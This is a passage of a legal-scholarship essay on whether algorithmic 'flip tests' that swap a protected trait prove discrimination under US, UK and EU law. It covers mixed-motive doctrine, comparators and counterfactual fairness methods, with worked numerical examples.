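If knowledge creates liability, a company can protect itself by never running the test. Disparate impact law has been the main legal reason not to do this. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, points out that liability for outcomes gives a company a reason to find problems before it gets sued. The federal retreat from disparate impact has weakened that incentive, but some states still provide it. In July 2025 the lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who said it had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

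A company may also worry about whether it can legally act on bad test results. Banks and colleagues warn that if an employer retrains a model to narrow a racial gap, a court might treat this as discrimination, much as the Supreme Court did when New Haven discarded its firefighters' exam results. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), thinks the danger is smaller. She argues that no prediction problem has a single correct model, so nobody is entitled to the results of a biased one, and that an employer who removes an unfair obstacle is not preferring one group over another.

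Kim's argument is especially strong for flips. New Haven discarded its exam results because of the race of the people who had passed. A lender that deletes a 4-point deduction for group B, by contrast, removes race from its decisions. It would be very odd if keeping the deduction and deleting it both broke the law.

Courts could also discourage deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company can count as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. An employer that cancelled a flip test because it expected bad results would come close to meeting that standard, but an employer that had never thought of testing would not.

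Bathaee proposes a broader reform that would largely keep the present intent rules where AI only assists a human decision. Where the AI acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what constraints its makers or users placed on it and how vigilantly they monitored it. A company that ran flip tests and acted on the results would then be safer from liability than one that didn't test.

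### Motive in Britain and the European Union

British law puts much less weight on the defendant's state of mind. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a husband and wife of the same age went to a council swimming pool that was free for people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. She swam free and he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, asked whether he would have received the same treatment but for his sex. Brightmine's *Sex discrimination* (1990) reports that the court treated the council's intention, motive, reason and purpose as irrelevant.

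Under this rule, the invented lender could not defend its 12 flips by showing that nobody knew of the deduction, although it could still dispute the comparison. The outcome for the résumé model is less certain, because later judges have confined the *James* approach to criteria that are discriminatory in themselves. In other cases they examine why the decision-maker acted, although the House of Lords accepted in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999) that the reason can be unconscious. A British court would have to decide whether a pattern inside a model is more like a criterion or an unconscious reason. Either answer would help the applicant more than the American focus on purpose does.

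The EU's highest court reasoned similarly in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had put meters about six metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, and at ordinary height elsewhere. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained the practice for reasons relating to the residents' ethnic origin. The court considered the company's reasons, though it did not require hostility towards Roma people, so *CHEZ* doesn't make every flip unlawful by itself.

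Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, express UK anti-discrimination law mathematically. A model uses a person's features *x* to estimate the probability p̂(*y*|*x*) of an outcome *y*, such as default. The lender then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, where *u*(*a*, *y*) is the value of that action to the lender if *y* happens. A protected trait could cause a flip by affecting either *u* or p̂. The lender might demand a higher expected profit before lending to group B, which changes *u*, or the model might predict more defaults in group B, which changes p̂. They say the test for direct discrimination is whether the person would have received the same action but for the trait, and that intention is irrelevant.

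They also propose a standard for the model's errors, which they call conditional estimation parity. The error ε is the estimated probability minus the true one. Among people with the same legitimate features *x*ₗ, such as income and debts, the average error should not depend on the protected trait *x*ₚ:

E[ε | *x*ₚ, *x*ₗ] = E[ε | *x*ₗ]

For example, suppose that among applicants with the same income and debt, 8% default in both group A and group B. A model that predicts 8% for group A and 10% for group B violates the standard. If 10% of those in group B did default, the same model would satisfy the standard, even though changing an applicant's group in the input could still flip a decision.

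Sargeant and Magnusson defend some reliance on true differences by citing statutory exceptions, including one for age in financial services. Outside those exceptions, their standard is hard to reconcile with the rule that defendants generally can't justify direct discrimination. They acknowledge that the UK has no legal guidance on how true probabilities and protected traits interact in automated decisions.

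In UK law, using a proxy that corresponds exactly to a protected trait can also be direct discrimination, so a hiring model that marks people down for maternity leave could be directly discriminatory even if it has no field for sex. A postcode doesn't correspond exactly to race, so a claimant would normally have to argue indirect discrimination, which the defendant can try to justify. An insurer pricing flood risk has a good reason to use postcodes, but a university choosing students probably doesn't.

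Sargeant and Magnusson describe a European case in which flips played a part. A bank in Finland refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system used his age, sex, first language and place of residence, and the bank did not ask about his income. The Finnish anti-discrimination ombudsman showed that he would have had enough points if he had been at least 51 rather than in his thirties, or if his first language had been Swedish. The tribunal agreed that he would also have got the credit if he had been a woman. It found direct discrimination, prohibited the practice and backed the ban with a conditional fine.

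### What would settle the question in the United States

Settling the American dispute would take an appellate ruling on a model that infers the protected trait. The ideal case would involve a hiring model that has no race field but consistently flips its decision when a tester changes the applicant's name, and an employer that neither wanted the flips nor knew about them. The court would have to decide whether a model's learned pattern can be a facial classification. If it can, the employer's ignorance would matter little. Otherwise, plaintiffs would need evidence of knowledge or purpose as well as flips.

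Two lawsuits have come close to raising this question. In 2022 the federal government sued Meta for intentional race discrimination, alleging that Facebook's algorithms steered housing ads by race, disproportionately showing Black users homes in mostly Black areas and white users homes in mostly white ones. Meta soon settled and agreed to add a second algorithm to rebalance the results, as *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* recounts. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the trial judge dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim in 2024 because she saw too little sign of intent, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. A ruling by one appeals court would bind only the trial courts in its region, so a nationwide answer would have to come from the Supreme Court or Congress.

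## Mixed-motive law when a trait moves the score but not the outcome

Even if a court accepts that the invented lender's deduction is disparate treatment, most of the rejected applicants can't show that it caused their rejection, because the lender would have rejected 388 of the 400 anyway. American employment law has an easier rule for people in this position, called the mixed-motive rule. An employer can be liable because a protected trait played a part in its decision, even if the decision would have been the same without it.

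The rule is part of Title VII, which doesn't cover lending, so suppose a warehouse uses the same model to hire staff and takes everyone who scores 600 or more. With the same numbers as before, the warehouse rejects 400 of its 1,000 applicants from group B and would have hired 12 of those 400 without the 4-point deduction.

### From *Price Waterhouse* to *Desert Palace*

The rule began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins was a senior manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse and the only woman among that year's 88 candidates for partnership. She had played a key role in winning a State Department contract worth about $25 million. The firm put her candidacy on hold.

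The firm had two kinds of reason for its decision about Hopkins. She was often abrasive with staff, and the trial judge accepted that the firm had not invented this complaint. But some partners also disliked her manner because she was a woman. One recommended "a course at charm school", and the partner who explained the decision to her advised her to dress more femininely and wear make-up and jewellery.

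The firm argued that Hopkins had to prove that her sex changed the result, while Hopkins argued that an employer breaks the law whenever sex plays any part. Justice Brennan, writing for four justices, concluded that once a worker proves that her sex played a part in the decision, making it a "motivating factor", the employer must prove that it would have decided the same way without it. An employer that proves this same-decision defence is not liable. Two more justices agreed that the burden should shift, but disagreed with Brennan about the evidence. The case went back to the trial judge, who ruled that the firm had not proved the defence and ordered it to make Hopkins a partner.

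Congress changed the rule in 1991, as Hillel Bavli recounts in *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* (2021). Under the amended Title VII, a worker who proves that a protected trait was a motivating factor has proved a violation, even if other factors also motivated the employer. The same-decision defence, in which the employer proves it would have made the same decision without the trait, now only limits what the worker can recover.

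That left a dispute about whether workers needed direct evidence, such as the partners' remarks in *Price Waterhouse*. Justice O'Connor had wanted such evidence in that case, and a Las Vegas hotel relied on her opinion to defend firing Catharina Costa after a fight with a male colleague. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Relaxes Proof Requirements in EEO Cases*, the Ninth Circuit thought that the 1991 Act had "wholly abrogated" O'Connor's requirement. In *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that workers do not need direct evidence. This helps anyone with a flip test, because an applicant rejected by software will rarely have a manager's remark to quote.

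Plaintiffs still can't use the mixed-motive route for many claims. Age claims against private, state and local employers, retaliation claims under Title VII and race claims under section 1981 all require but-for causation. In *Comcast*, the Supreme Court pointed out that Congress had amended section 1981 in the same 1991 Act without mentioning motivating factors. Bavli reports that the appeals courts disagree on whether disability claims require but-for causation.

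### What the 400 could recover

Brennan explained "motivating" by imagining that the employer is asked for its reasons at the moment of the decision and answers truthfully. A scoring model can't be questioned this way, but anyone with access can read how it calculated a score. The man with 580 points earned 584 for his record and lost 4 for his group. His group therefore contributed to the score the warehouse acted on, as it did for all 400.

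The warehouse could reply that 4 points did not motivate the rejection of a man who missed the cut-off by 20. O'Connor might have agreed, since she wanted proof that the employer had relied substantially on the trait. But the 1991 Act sets no minimum size for the trait's effect, and it covers "any employment practice", which could include the scoring itself. On that reading, even the 600 people in group B whom the warehouse hired lost points illegally, although they would have little to sue over unless the score also affected their pay or shifts.

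The warehouse then raises the same-decision defence. Even with the 4 points restored, 388 applicants score 599 or less, so the defence succeeds against them but fails against the other 12.

A court can order the warehouse to hire the 12 with back pay. It can also award compensatory damages and, if the warehouse acted with malice or reckless indifference, punitive damages. Title VII caps the two combined at $50,000 to $300,000 per person, depending on the employer's size. If A and B are racial groups, the 12 can also sue under section 1981, which has no cap.

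The 388 get neither jobs nor money. A court can declare that the warehouse broke the law, order it to remove the deduction and make it pay some of their legal fees. The order helps anyone who plans to apply again. For the others, the fee award may matter mainly because it gives a lawyer some reason to take the case.

### Computing the defence

In Hopkins's case, nobody could ask the partners to decide again without the remarks about her sex, and the justices disagreed about what could replace such a test. Justice White would have accepted credible testimony from the employer that its legitimate reasons alone would have led to the same decision. Justice Brennan found it baffling to give special weight to the word of an employer whom a court had disbelieved about its motives. He wanted objective evidence in most cases, which the warehouse can supply by running the model again.

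Brennan also limited the defence to reasons that actually motivated the decision at the time, so a reason that would merely have justified it is not enough. Suppose one of the 12 has no forklift licence, and the warehouse first mentions this in court. If the model had no data on licences and nobody at the warehouse checked them, the missing licence can't support a same-decision defence.

The two sides could still disagree about which model to run. The applicant with 597 points will change her group in the model that rejected her, which raises her score to 601. The warehouse might answer that it would have trained a different model if it had ignored group membership. That model might rely more on addresses, which partly reveal the group, and give her 599. Brennan's focus on the employer's actual reasons at the time of the decision favours using the original model. Otherwise the warehouse could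 excuse its use of the trait by showing that a proxy would have done nearly as much harm.

A plaintiff also needs the applicants' scores. A tester who can see only "hire" or "reject" will find the 12 flips but no evidence of a violation against any of the other 388 applicants. If the warehouse won't disclose the scores but lets her run the model, she can find the difference in scores indirectly. She takes the man with 580 points and adds months of work experience to his file until the model accepts him, then changes his group and repeats the test from his original file. If each month is worth one point, he needs 20 extra months as a member of group B and 16 as a member of group A.

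### Federal workers and age

When federal workers bring age claims, a flip test can examine the score itself. Under their statute, personnel actions "shall be made free from any discrimination based on age". In *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), a case brought by a Veterans Affairs pharmacist, Justice Alito wrote for the Supreme Court that "based on age" describes the discrimination, not the personnel action. Age therefore has to be a but-for cause of the different treatment, but not of the final decision.

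Alito's example closely resembles the warehouse case. An employer scores two candidates for a promotion and deducts five points from anyone over 40. A 35-year-old has 90 points. A 55-year-old has 85, which the deduction reduces to 80. The younger candidate gets the promotion and would have got it without the deduction, but the employer has still broken the law. A flip test that recorded only who was promoted would miss the effect of age. If the tester also records the scores, changing the older candidate's age to 35 raises that candidate's score from 80 to 85, which proves what Alito's reading requires.

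The remedies are much like those for the 388. The older candidate can ask for an injunction or other forward-looking relief. To get the promotion or back pay, she must prove that her age changed the outcome, whereas under Title VII the employer would have to prove that the trait did not change it.

Federal bodies use scores in which age counts. In 2022 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee considered the case of Lutes, a man over 40 whom the military's Central Command had screened for cardiovascular risk. The screening had traditionally used the Framingham tool, which estimates risk from age, smoking and several other factors. Lutes smoked about a pack a day, which the court noted made additional factors more likely to push him over the limit. Changing his age would flip the result if age pushed him over, but not if he was already over the limit without it, which would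 put him in the same position as Alito's 55-year-old.

### Two traits, each enough on its own

Suppose the warehouse's model also subtracts 4 points from women. A woman in group B applies with a record worth 602 points. The table shows how the model would score that record for each combination of group and sex:

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 602, hire | 598, reject |
| Group B | 598, reject | 594, reject |

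She scores 594. Changing only her group raises her score to 598, and so does changing only her sex, so neither change flips the decision. But a man in group A with the same record gets the job. If a court changes only one trait at a time, neither trait is a but-for cause, even though the two deductions together are the only reason she was not hired.

Brennan used a similar example in *Price Waterhouse* to explain why "because of" should not mean but-for causation. Two forces push an object, and either one alone would have moved it. Under a strict but-for test, neither force caused the movement, and Brennan thought that could not be right.

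Title VII handles her case fairly well. Each trait is a motivating factor. The warehouse might defend against each claim by saying that it would have rejected her for the other trait anyway. But Brennan required the employer to show that its *legitimate* reason, standing alone, would have led to the same decision, and her legitimate record is worth 602 points. The warehouse could argue for a literal reading of the 1991 Act, which refers to the absence of "the impermissible motivating factor" in the singular, but a court seems unlikely to accept one kind of illegal discrimination as a defense to another.

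She would be worse off if the traits were age and sex, because an age claim against a private employer requires proof that age was a but-for cause, and the warehouse could argue that the deduction for women would have been enough on its own.

A tester can catch this problem by changing the traits together as well as separately. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a similar test for a regulator that can run a bank's model but can't see inside it. The regulator fixes the variables that the bank may legitimately use, such as salary, and checks whether changing the sensitive variables ever changes the outcome. This would expose the two deductions. Five traits with two values each give 32 versions of an applicant to test. But because Chockler and Halpern's test compares only outcomes, it would not flag the treatment of the man with 580 points.

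### A change in the odds

Now suppose the warehouse replaces the scoring model with a language model that answers "hire" or "reject" with some randomness. For one résumé, the chance of "hire" is 0.55 with the name Greg and 0.40 with the name Jamal. The real applicant is named Jamal, and the warehouse runs his résumé through the model once and rejects him.

He would learn very little from running one more pair. The two names would get the same answer in 49% of pairs, Greg alone would be accepted in 33%, and Jamal alone in 18%. To show the drop in acceptance probability from 0.55 to 0.40, the tester has to run each version hundreds of times or get the probabilities from the model itself.

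If the drop in score reflects race, it is good evidence that race was a motivating factor. The same-decision defence is harder to assess, because it depends on what happens to the random element when the name changes.

Imagine that each run draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the applicant if the number is below his chance of acceptance. Jamal's rejection means that his number was at least 0.40. With the same number and the name Greg, he would have been accepted only if it was below 0.55. The probability of that is

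(0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25.

On this calculation, the warehouse can show that it would probably have rejected him anyway. But if changing the name also means drawing a new number, he would have had a 55% chance of acceptance, so the defence fails.

The *Bostock* approach of changing one thing at a time suggests keeping the same number, which is bad for applicants like Jamal. Among 1,000 of them, the model would reject 600, including 150 who would have been hired under the other name. The warehouse could defeat each claim for damages by pointing out that the claimant was probably one of the other 450.

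If the software saved the random seed that determines the draws, an expert may be able to identify the 150. If it did not, the applicants could cite an earlier labour case on which Brennan relied. In that case, an employer that had acted partly on an illegal motive bore the risk that its legal and illegal motives could not be separated.

### Bavli's alternative

Bavli thinks both causal tests are inadequate. The but-for test is too strict because an employer can tell a Black applicant that he will hire only white people and still escape liability if a better-qualified white person also applied.

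Bavli objects to the motivating-factor test because it doesn't measure causation and leaves juries to rely on intuition. Suppose a racist employer rejects a Black applicant for a delivery job, but the applicant has no driving licence. It is unclear whether race motivated the rejection, or whether the answer depends on what the employer was consciously thinking. Bavli worries that this uncertainty could discourage employers from creating jobs. The complaint about vagueness is weaker for a scoring model, where the deduction is visible in the arithmetic. But he would still say that deducting points is misconduct and that whether it harmed anyone is a separate question, which is the criticism he makes of Alito's example in *Babb*.

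Bavli's alternative is a "factorial" approach, named after experiments that vary several factors at once. Suppose two fires reach a lodge at the same moment, and either would have destroyed it. The but-for test takes the second fire as given, so the first makes no difference. Bavli would also ask whether the first fire would have made a difference without the second. If it makes a difference in either comparison, it is a cause. The formal version is the NESS test, under which a cause is a "necessary element of a sufficient set" of conditions for the outcome.

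Bavli's test works for the woman who lost points for both race and sex. Without the deduction for sex, her race determines whether she scores 602 or 598, and the reverse is also true, so both traits are causes. Because Bavli thinks that phrases like "because of" already cover his test, she could use it under the age statute too. For the language model, a court can treat the random number as the second factor. The name changes the outcome for some random numbers, so it would count as a cause of Jamal's rejection, and the court could base his damages on the 15-point drop in his chances.

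The 388 are less straightforward. If the man with 580 points had had a slightly better record, the deduction would have lost him the job, which seems to make his group a cause. But Bavli excludes cases in which something the trait could not affect, such as the missing driving licence, had already settled the outcome. He thinks weak qualifications usually don't settle it in advance, because a woman's sex may affect an employer's opinion of her qualifications. The warehouse's scoring model, however, gives the man 584 points for his record whatever his group, so under Bavli's rule his record had already settled the outcome and the deduction was not a cause. The exclusion would not obviously apply to Jamal, since a language model might judge his experience differently because of his name.

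The main objection to the factorial approach is that it could pay people for jobs they would not have got anyway. The Supreme Court said in *Babb* that a remedy should not leave a worker better off than she would have been without the discrimination. Title VII also bars damages when the same-decision defence succeeds, so courts could not adopt this part of the proposal in Title VII cases unless Congress amended the statute.

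Bavli answers that courts can reduce the damages by averaging over the possible combinations of factors. If an employer promotes strongly qualified men but no weakly qualified men and no women, sex makes a difference at one of the two levels of qualification. The court could then start from 50% of the full damages. Bavli concedes that the method is imprecise.

With a score, the award depends heavily on how someone divides the qualifications. Suppose a court ignored the exclusion and treated the deduction as a cause for all 388, and that each job was worth $40,000. If the court used two levels, "borderline" and "weak", and the deduction mattered only at the "borderline" level, each of the 388 would get half the job's value, or $20,000. If it averaged over the 1,000 actual applicants in group B, the deduction would matter for 12 of them, or 1.2%, and each of the 388 would get $480.

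## The view that a swap makes the wrong comparison

The but-for test and the mixed-motive rule both compare an applicant with a copy of her own file in which the tester has changed one thing. That may not be the right comparison. Discrimination cases usually depend on how the defendant treated another person, called a comparator, and a copy of a file is not a person. Some scholars doubt the comparison for a different reason, which is that if the applicant had been white or male all her life, much of the rest of her file would probably have been different.

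### A colleague who matches in all material respects

Few American workers have direct proof of why an employer rejected them, so courts let them prove discrimination in stages, which the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job in layoffs and then joined a protest that blocked the roads to the factory with stalled cars. When the company advertised for mechanics again, it turned him down, citing the protest. The Court held that an applicant makes an initial case by showing that he belongs to a racial minority, that he was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason, and the applicant can try to show that the reason is a pretext. The Court thought evidence that the company had kept or rehired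 white workers who had done something comparably serious would be especially relevant.

Those white workers would have been comparators. Lower courts came to expect a comparator in most discipline and dismissal cases, but disagreed about how similar one had to be. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia required someone "similarly situated in all material respects". Jacqueline Lewis, a Black police detective, had suffered a heart attack, and her doctor wrote that nobody should use a Taser or pepper spray on or near her. The department put her on unpaid leave and later dismissed her. She pointed to two white male officers who had failed fitness tests and had been given 90 days to correct the problem. The court rejected them as comparators because their cases arose years later, under a different policy, and involved a different kind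 of problem.

According to *Lewis*, a good comparator will usually share the claimant's basic conduct, work history and supervisor, and will have been subject to the same policy. A swapped file would meet this standard very well because it shares all the information the model had. But American courts normally look for a real colleague, and an employer could argue that its treatment of a made-up applicant is not treatment of anyone.

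The best answer is that a real comparator is only a way to answer a hypothetical question. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.* (1996), another appeals court said that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". The philosopher Lily Hu discusses this passage in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) and notes that legal scholars do not regard the decision as a major one.

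Requiring a real person as the comparison can also make a claim almost impossible to prove. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a criminal case in which she was an expert witness. Federal agents in New York had run 18 sting operations against people willing to rob drug dealers, and none of the 95 defendants was white. The judge refused even to order the government to disclose its records, partly because the defendants had not found a comparable white person who told an informant about robbing drug dealers and was then left alone. The defendants could hardly have known of such a person, but someone with access to a model does not need to find one.

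American workers can also proceed without a comparator if they have what courts call a "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence. In *Smith v. Lockheed-Martin Corp.* (2011), the company had fired a white supervisor for forwarding a racist email but had only suspended Black employees who sent racist emails about white people. Those employees may have been poor comparators, since they were not supervisors, but the court sent the case to a jury, partly because managers had used a spreadsheet that listed each offender's race. Lewis also got a jury trial this way after losing on comparators. In *Tynes v. Florida Department of Juvenile Justice* (2023), the same appeals court stressed that *McDonnell Douglas* is only a way of organising evidence, and that the ultimate question is whether the employer discriminated.

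A flip test is therefore fairly secure in American law as one part of a "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence, even if a judge refuses to treat the altered copy as a comparator. In a hiring case, the comparator question may not arise at first, because under *McDonnell Douglas* the plaintiff can instead show that the employer kept looking for applicants.

### A comparator who need not exist

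In Britain, the comparator can be hypothetical, because section 13 of the Equality Act 2010 covers how the defendant "would treat" others. Section 23 requires "no material difference" between the claimant's circumstances and the comparator's.

The leading case is *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003). Joan Shamoon, a chief inspector in Northern Ireland, lost her role appraising constables after some of them complained about how she did it. Two male chief inspectors in the same branch kept doing appraisals. The House of Lords held that they were not valid comparators because nobody had complained about them. The right comparator was a hypothetical male chief inspector who had faced similar complaints. Shamoon lost because she had no evidence that her superiors would have treated him better.

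A flip test supplies the kind of evidence that the claimant in *Shamoon* lacked. If the decision-maker had been a model, she could have changed her sex in the file, left the complaints in place and run the model again. Lord Nicholls also suggested in that case that tribunals could often avoid arguments about comparators by asking why the claimant received the treatment she did. If a copy of the file that differs only in sex gets a better result, that largely answers the question.

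Sargeant and Magnusson explain that the claimant must first produce enough evidence to show that unlawful discrimination may have occurred. The defendant then has to disprove it. EU directives divide the burden of proof in the same way, and their definition of direct discrimination allows a comparison with how another person "would be treated in a comparable situation". The EU's highest court requires the situations to be comparable, not identical, and judges comparability in light of the particular benefit at stake.

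A swapped file therefore fits British and EU law much better than American law, but the tester must still decide which circumstances are material. Suppose a tester changes Emma to Edward on a résumé that says "captain of the women's rugby team". If the tester leaves that line alone, Edward's résumé is odd in a way that Emma's was not. If the tester changes it to the men's team, a second feature has been altered to fit the first. Pregnancy is harder still, because no man can share it. The EU court addressed this in *Dekker* (1990), holding that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even if no man applied. In pregnancy cases, the useful flip test compares the woman with herself when not pregnant.

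### Clara, Mike and Vincent

The rugby team example illustrates a general choice of comparator. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparator, who differs from the claimant only in the protected trait, from a *mutatis mutandis* ("changing what needs to be changed") comparator, whose other features are also adjusted for the trait's effects on them.

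In their example, a university grants tenure purely on the number of publications. It refuses Clara, who has 12. Mike also has 12 and was also refused, so comparing her with him suggests that the university treated her fairly. But Clara is a mother, and parenthood reduces women's publications more than men's, according to research on academic careers. If motherhood has reduced Clara's total by about six papers, her comparator is arguably Vincent, who has 18 and has just received tenure.

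Both versions need a measure of distance, *d*, between two people's features. If *x* is the claimant's record and *x*′ is the comparator's, the plain version requires *d*(*x*, *x*′) to be small. The adjusted version requires *d*(*g*(*x*, *a*), *x*′) to be small, where *a* is the claimant's protected trait and the function *g* estimates what her record would have been without the trait's effects. Alvarez and Ruggieri think the plain comparator is useful for finding direct discrimination, and they do not claim that the adjusted one is always better. But they insist that every choice of *d* is a moral judgement about who counts as similar.

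### Working out the adjusted file

To construct the function *g*, someone has to say what causes what. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) uses the example of a bank that approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her account balance exceeds $225,000. The bank's model has no information on sex, but in the invented population, being a woman lowers salary and lowers the balance both directly and through salary.

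The penalties vary from woman to woman, but it is easier to follow the method with fixed ones, set at their averages. Being a woman then takes $15,000 off salary and $1,200 off the balance, and each dollar of salary adds 30 cents to the balance. Take a woman who earns $85,000 and has $24,300 in the bank. Her total is $206,500, so the bank rejects her. The calculation of her counterfactual has three steps:

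1. **Abduction** works out what is particular to her apart from her sex. Adding back the penalty gives a salary of $100,000. Her balance is exactly what the equations predict for a woman on her salary, so it needs no personal correction.
2. **Action** sets her sex to male in the equations, which removes both penalties.
3. **Prediction** runs the equations forward again. Her salary becomes $100,000 and her balance 30% of that, or $30,000.

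The new total is $250,000, and the bank approves. A plain swap would have changed nothing, because a man with $85,000 and $24,300 also falls short.

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that this kind of change make no difference. In symbols, for every possible decision *y* and every other value *a*′ of the trait:

P(Ŷ[A←*a*](U) = *y* | X = *x*, A = *a*) = P(Ŷ[A←*a*′](U) = *y* | X = *x*, A = *a*)

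Here A is the protected trait, X is the rest of the person's record, and U is the set of factors that the trait does not cause, which abduction is used to estimate. Ŷ[A←*a*′] is the decision after the trait has been set to *a*′ and everything it affects has changed accordingly. The formula uses probabilities because the evidence usually leaves some doubt about U. In the fixed-penalty example there is no such doubt, and the woman's probability of approval is 0 on the left-hand side and 1 on the right, so the bank's model is not counterfactually fair to her.

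The result of a single comparison can be due to chance, so Alvarez and Ruggieri combine this with an older method called situation testing. The standard version takes a rejected woman and finds, say, the 15 women and the 15 men in the data whose finances are most like hers. If the bank rejected a larger share of the women, the method flags a possible case of discrimination. The counterfactual version uses the same 15 women but selects the 15 men whose finances are most like her adjusted finances.

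### What the two tests find

Alvarez and Ruggieri ran both versions on 5,000 synthetic loan applicants, of whom 1,712 were women. They also used survey data on 21,790 real applicants to American law schools. The survey did not supply the decisions. They invented an admissions rule, a weighted sum of grades and test scores with a cut-off so high that only 2.3% got in. With groups of 15, they found these numbers of possible cases, with the statistically significant ones in brackets:

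| Data | Trait | Standard test | Adjusted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic loans | Sex | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Law school | Race | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Law school | Sex | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |

The adjustment makes a large difference for loans and for race, but almost none for sex in the law school data. Presumably sex has only a small effect on grades and test scores in that causal model, so the adjusted man is much like the original woman.

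Even the 55 cases from the standard loan test need careful interpretation. The bank's model uses only salary and balance, so a man and a woman with identical finances always get the same decision, and a literal flip test would have found no cases. The standard test found some because its matches were imperfect. In these cases, the similar women had an average salary of $94,372 and an average balance of $26,093, which puts them just under the cut-off. The similar men averaged $96,182 and $26,347, which puts them just over it.

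In the other 233 loan cases, the result depends entirely on which men the women are compared with. On average, the bank rejected 92% of the women in the comparison groups, 99% of the men with similar finances and 5% of the men with adjusted finances. A court would see no sign of discrimination against these women if it accepted the men with similar finances as the comparator, but overwhelming evidence of it if it accepted the men with adjusted finances.

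Alvarez and Ruggieri also argue that a model can be counterfactually fair to a person and still discriminate against her. When they added each woman and her own counterfactual to the groups, they flagged 420 women, although only 376 had been rejected and had a counterfactual who was approved. The other 44 cases are less alarming than they sound, because many of these women had probably got their loans. The method tests every woman, whatever the bank decided, and the women grouped with these 44 had, on average, finances that the bank accepts.

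Their result for people with two protected traits matters more in practice. The adjusted test flagged 8 non-white women when they had to show discrimination by race and by sex separately, and 130 when "non-white woman" counted as a single trait. For most of the 130, changing sex alone made little difference, so a rule requiring proof on each trait would have excluded them.

All of these numbers depend on the causal model. Alvarez and Ruggieri knew the true equations for the loans because they had written them, but nobody knows the true equations for real people. They propose that the people with a stake in the system agree on a model, which seems optimistic when those people are on opposite sides of a lawsuit. They also concede that if everyone already knows that the data reflect a biased society, using the method to look for indirect discrimination "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy".

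Another option is to use a language model to estimate what else would differ if the protected trait did. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) point out that real data often do not contain enough information to identify the causal model. So they generate two copies of each record. In one, they change only the protected trait, as in an ordinary flip test. For the other, they prompt a small language model to also change whatever else the trait would plausibly have affected, while avoiding stereotypes. This takes little work and may be good enough for research, but in court the defendant would object that its liability should not depend on a language model's guess about what salary the claimant would have had as a man.

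### Whether race can be detached at all

Kohler-Hausmann thinks a swap test would be flawed even with a causal model. Most social scientists hold that race is a social construct. On this view, the categories "Black" and "white" came out of slavery, segregation, immigration law and much else, and they now consist of social relations and meanings. Skin colour and first names are signs of the category, so a test that changes the sign and keeps "everything else" the same treats race as if it were only the sign.

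She illustrates this with an imaginary island where a privileged class, the Royals, wear purple capes and carry sticks. When a Royal comes along the pavement, everyone else steps into the road. A visiting anthropologist could show that people stop stepping aside if she takes away a Royal's cape and stick. But unless she knew what Royals were, she wouldn't understand what was happening, and might conclude that the islanders had a strange preference about sticks.

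Statisticians raise a version of this objection. They usually define the effect of a treatment as the difference between what happens to a person with it and what would have happened to the same person without it, but nobody can assign a race to an adult and leave the rest of her life as it was. James Greiner and Donald Rubin suggested studying the decision-maker instead of the applicant, and defining the treatment as the moment when the decision-maker perceives the applicant's race, so that everything fixed before that moment can stay the same.

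Kohler-Hausmann replies that this only moves the problem to how the decision-maker perceives candidates. It assumes that an employer can see two candidates as identical except for their racial labels. But an employer who knows that a city neglected its schools in Black neighbourhoods, for example, may read the same high school diploma differently depending on the holder's race. The tester has to decide whether to give both candidates a diploma from a mostly white school, from an integrated one, or from the kind of school each would probably have attended. She can't decide without a view about what it would be fair for the employer to take into account.

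Hu adds that treating race as a detachable trait makes discrimination look like mere irrationality. If preferring Greg to Jamal were wrong only because names are irrelevant to the job, preferring Katie to Claire would be just as bad. In Phenomenal World she points out that nobody runs a study comparing Katie with Claire. Researchers compare Greg with Jamal because the two names stand for groups with very different histories.

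Kohler-Hausmann accepts that flip tests such as matched-résumé studies can produce evidence of discrimination. In her view, these studies persuade people because almost everyone already agrees that candidates with those credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race. On her account, the experiment relies on that moral judgement and does not replace it by isolating "race alone".

### Why signs may be enough for the law

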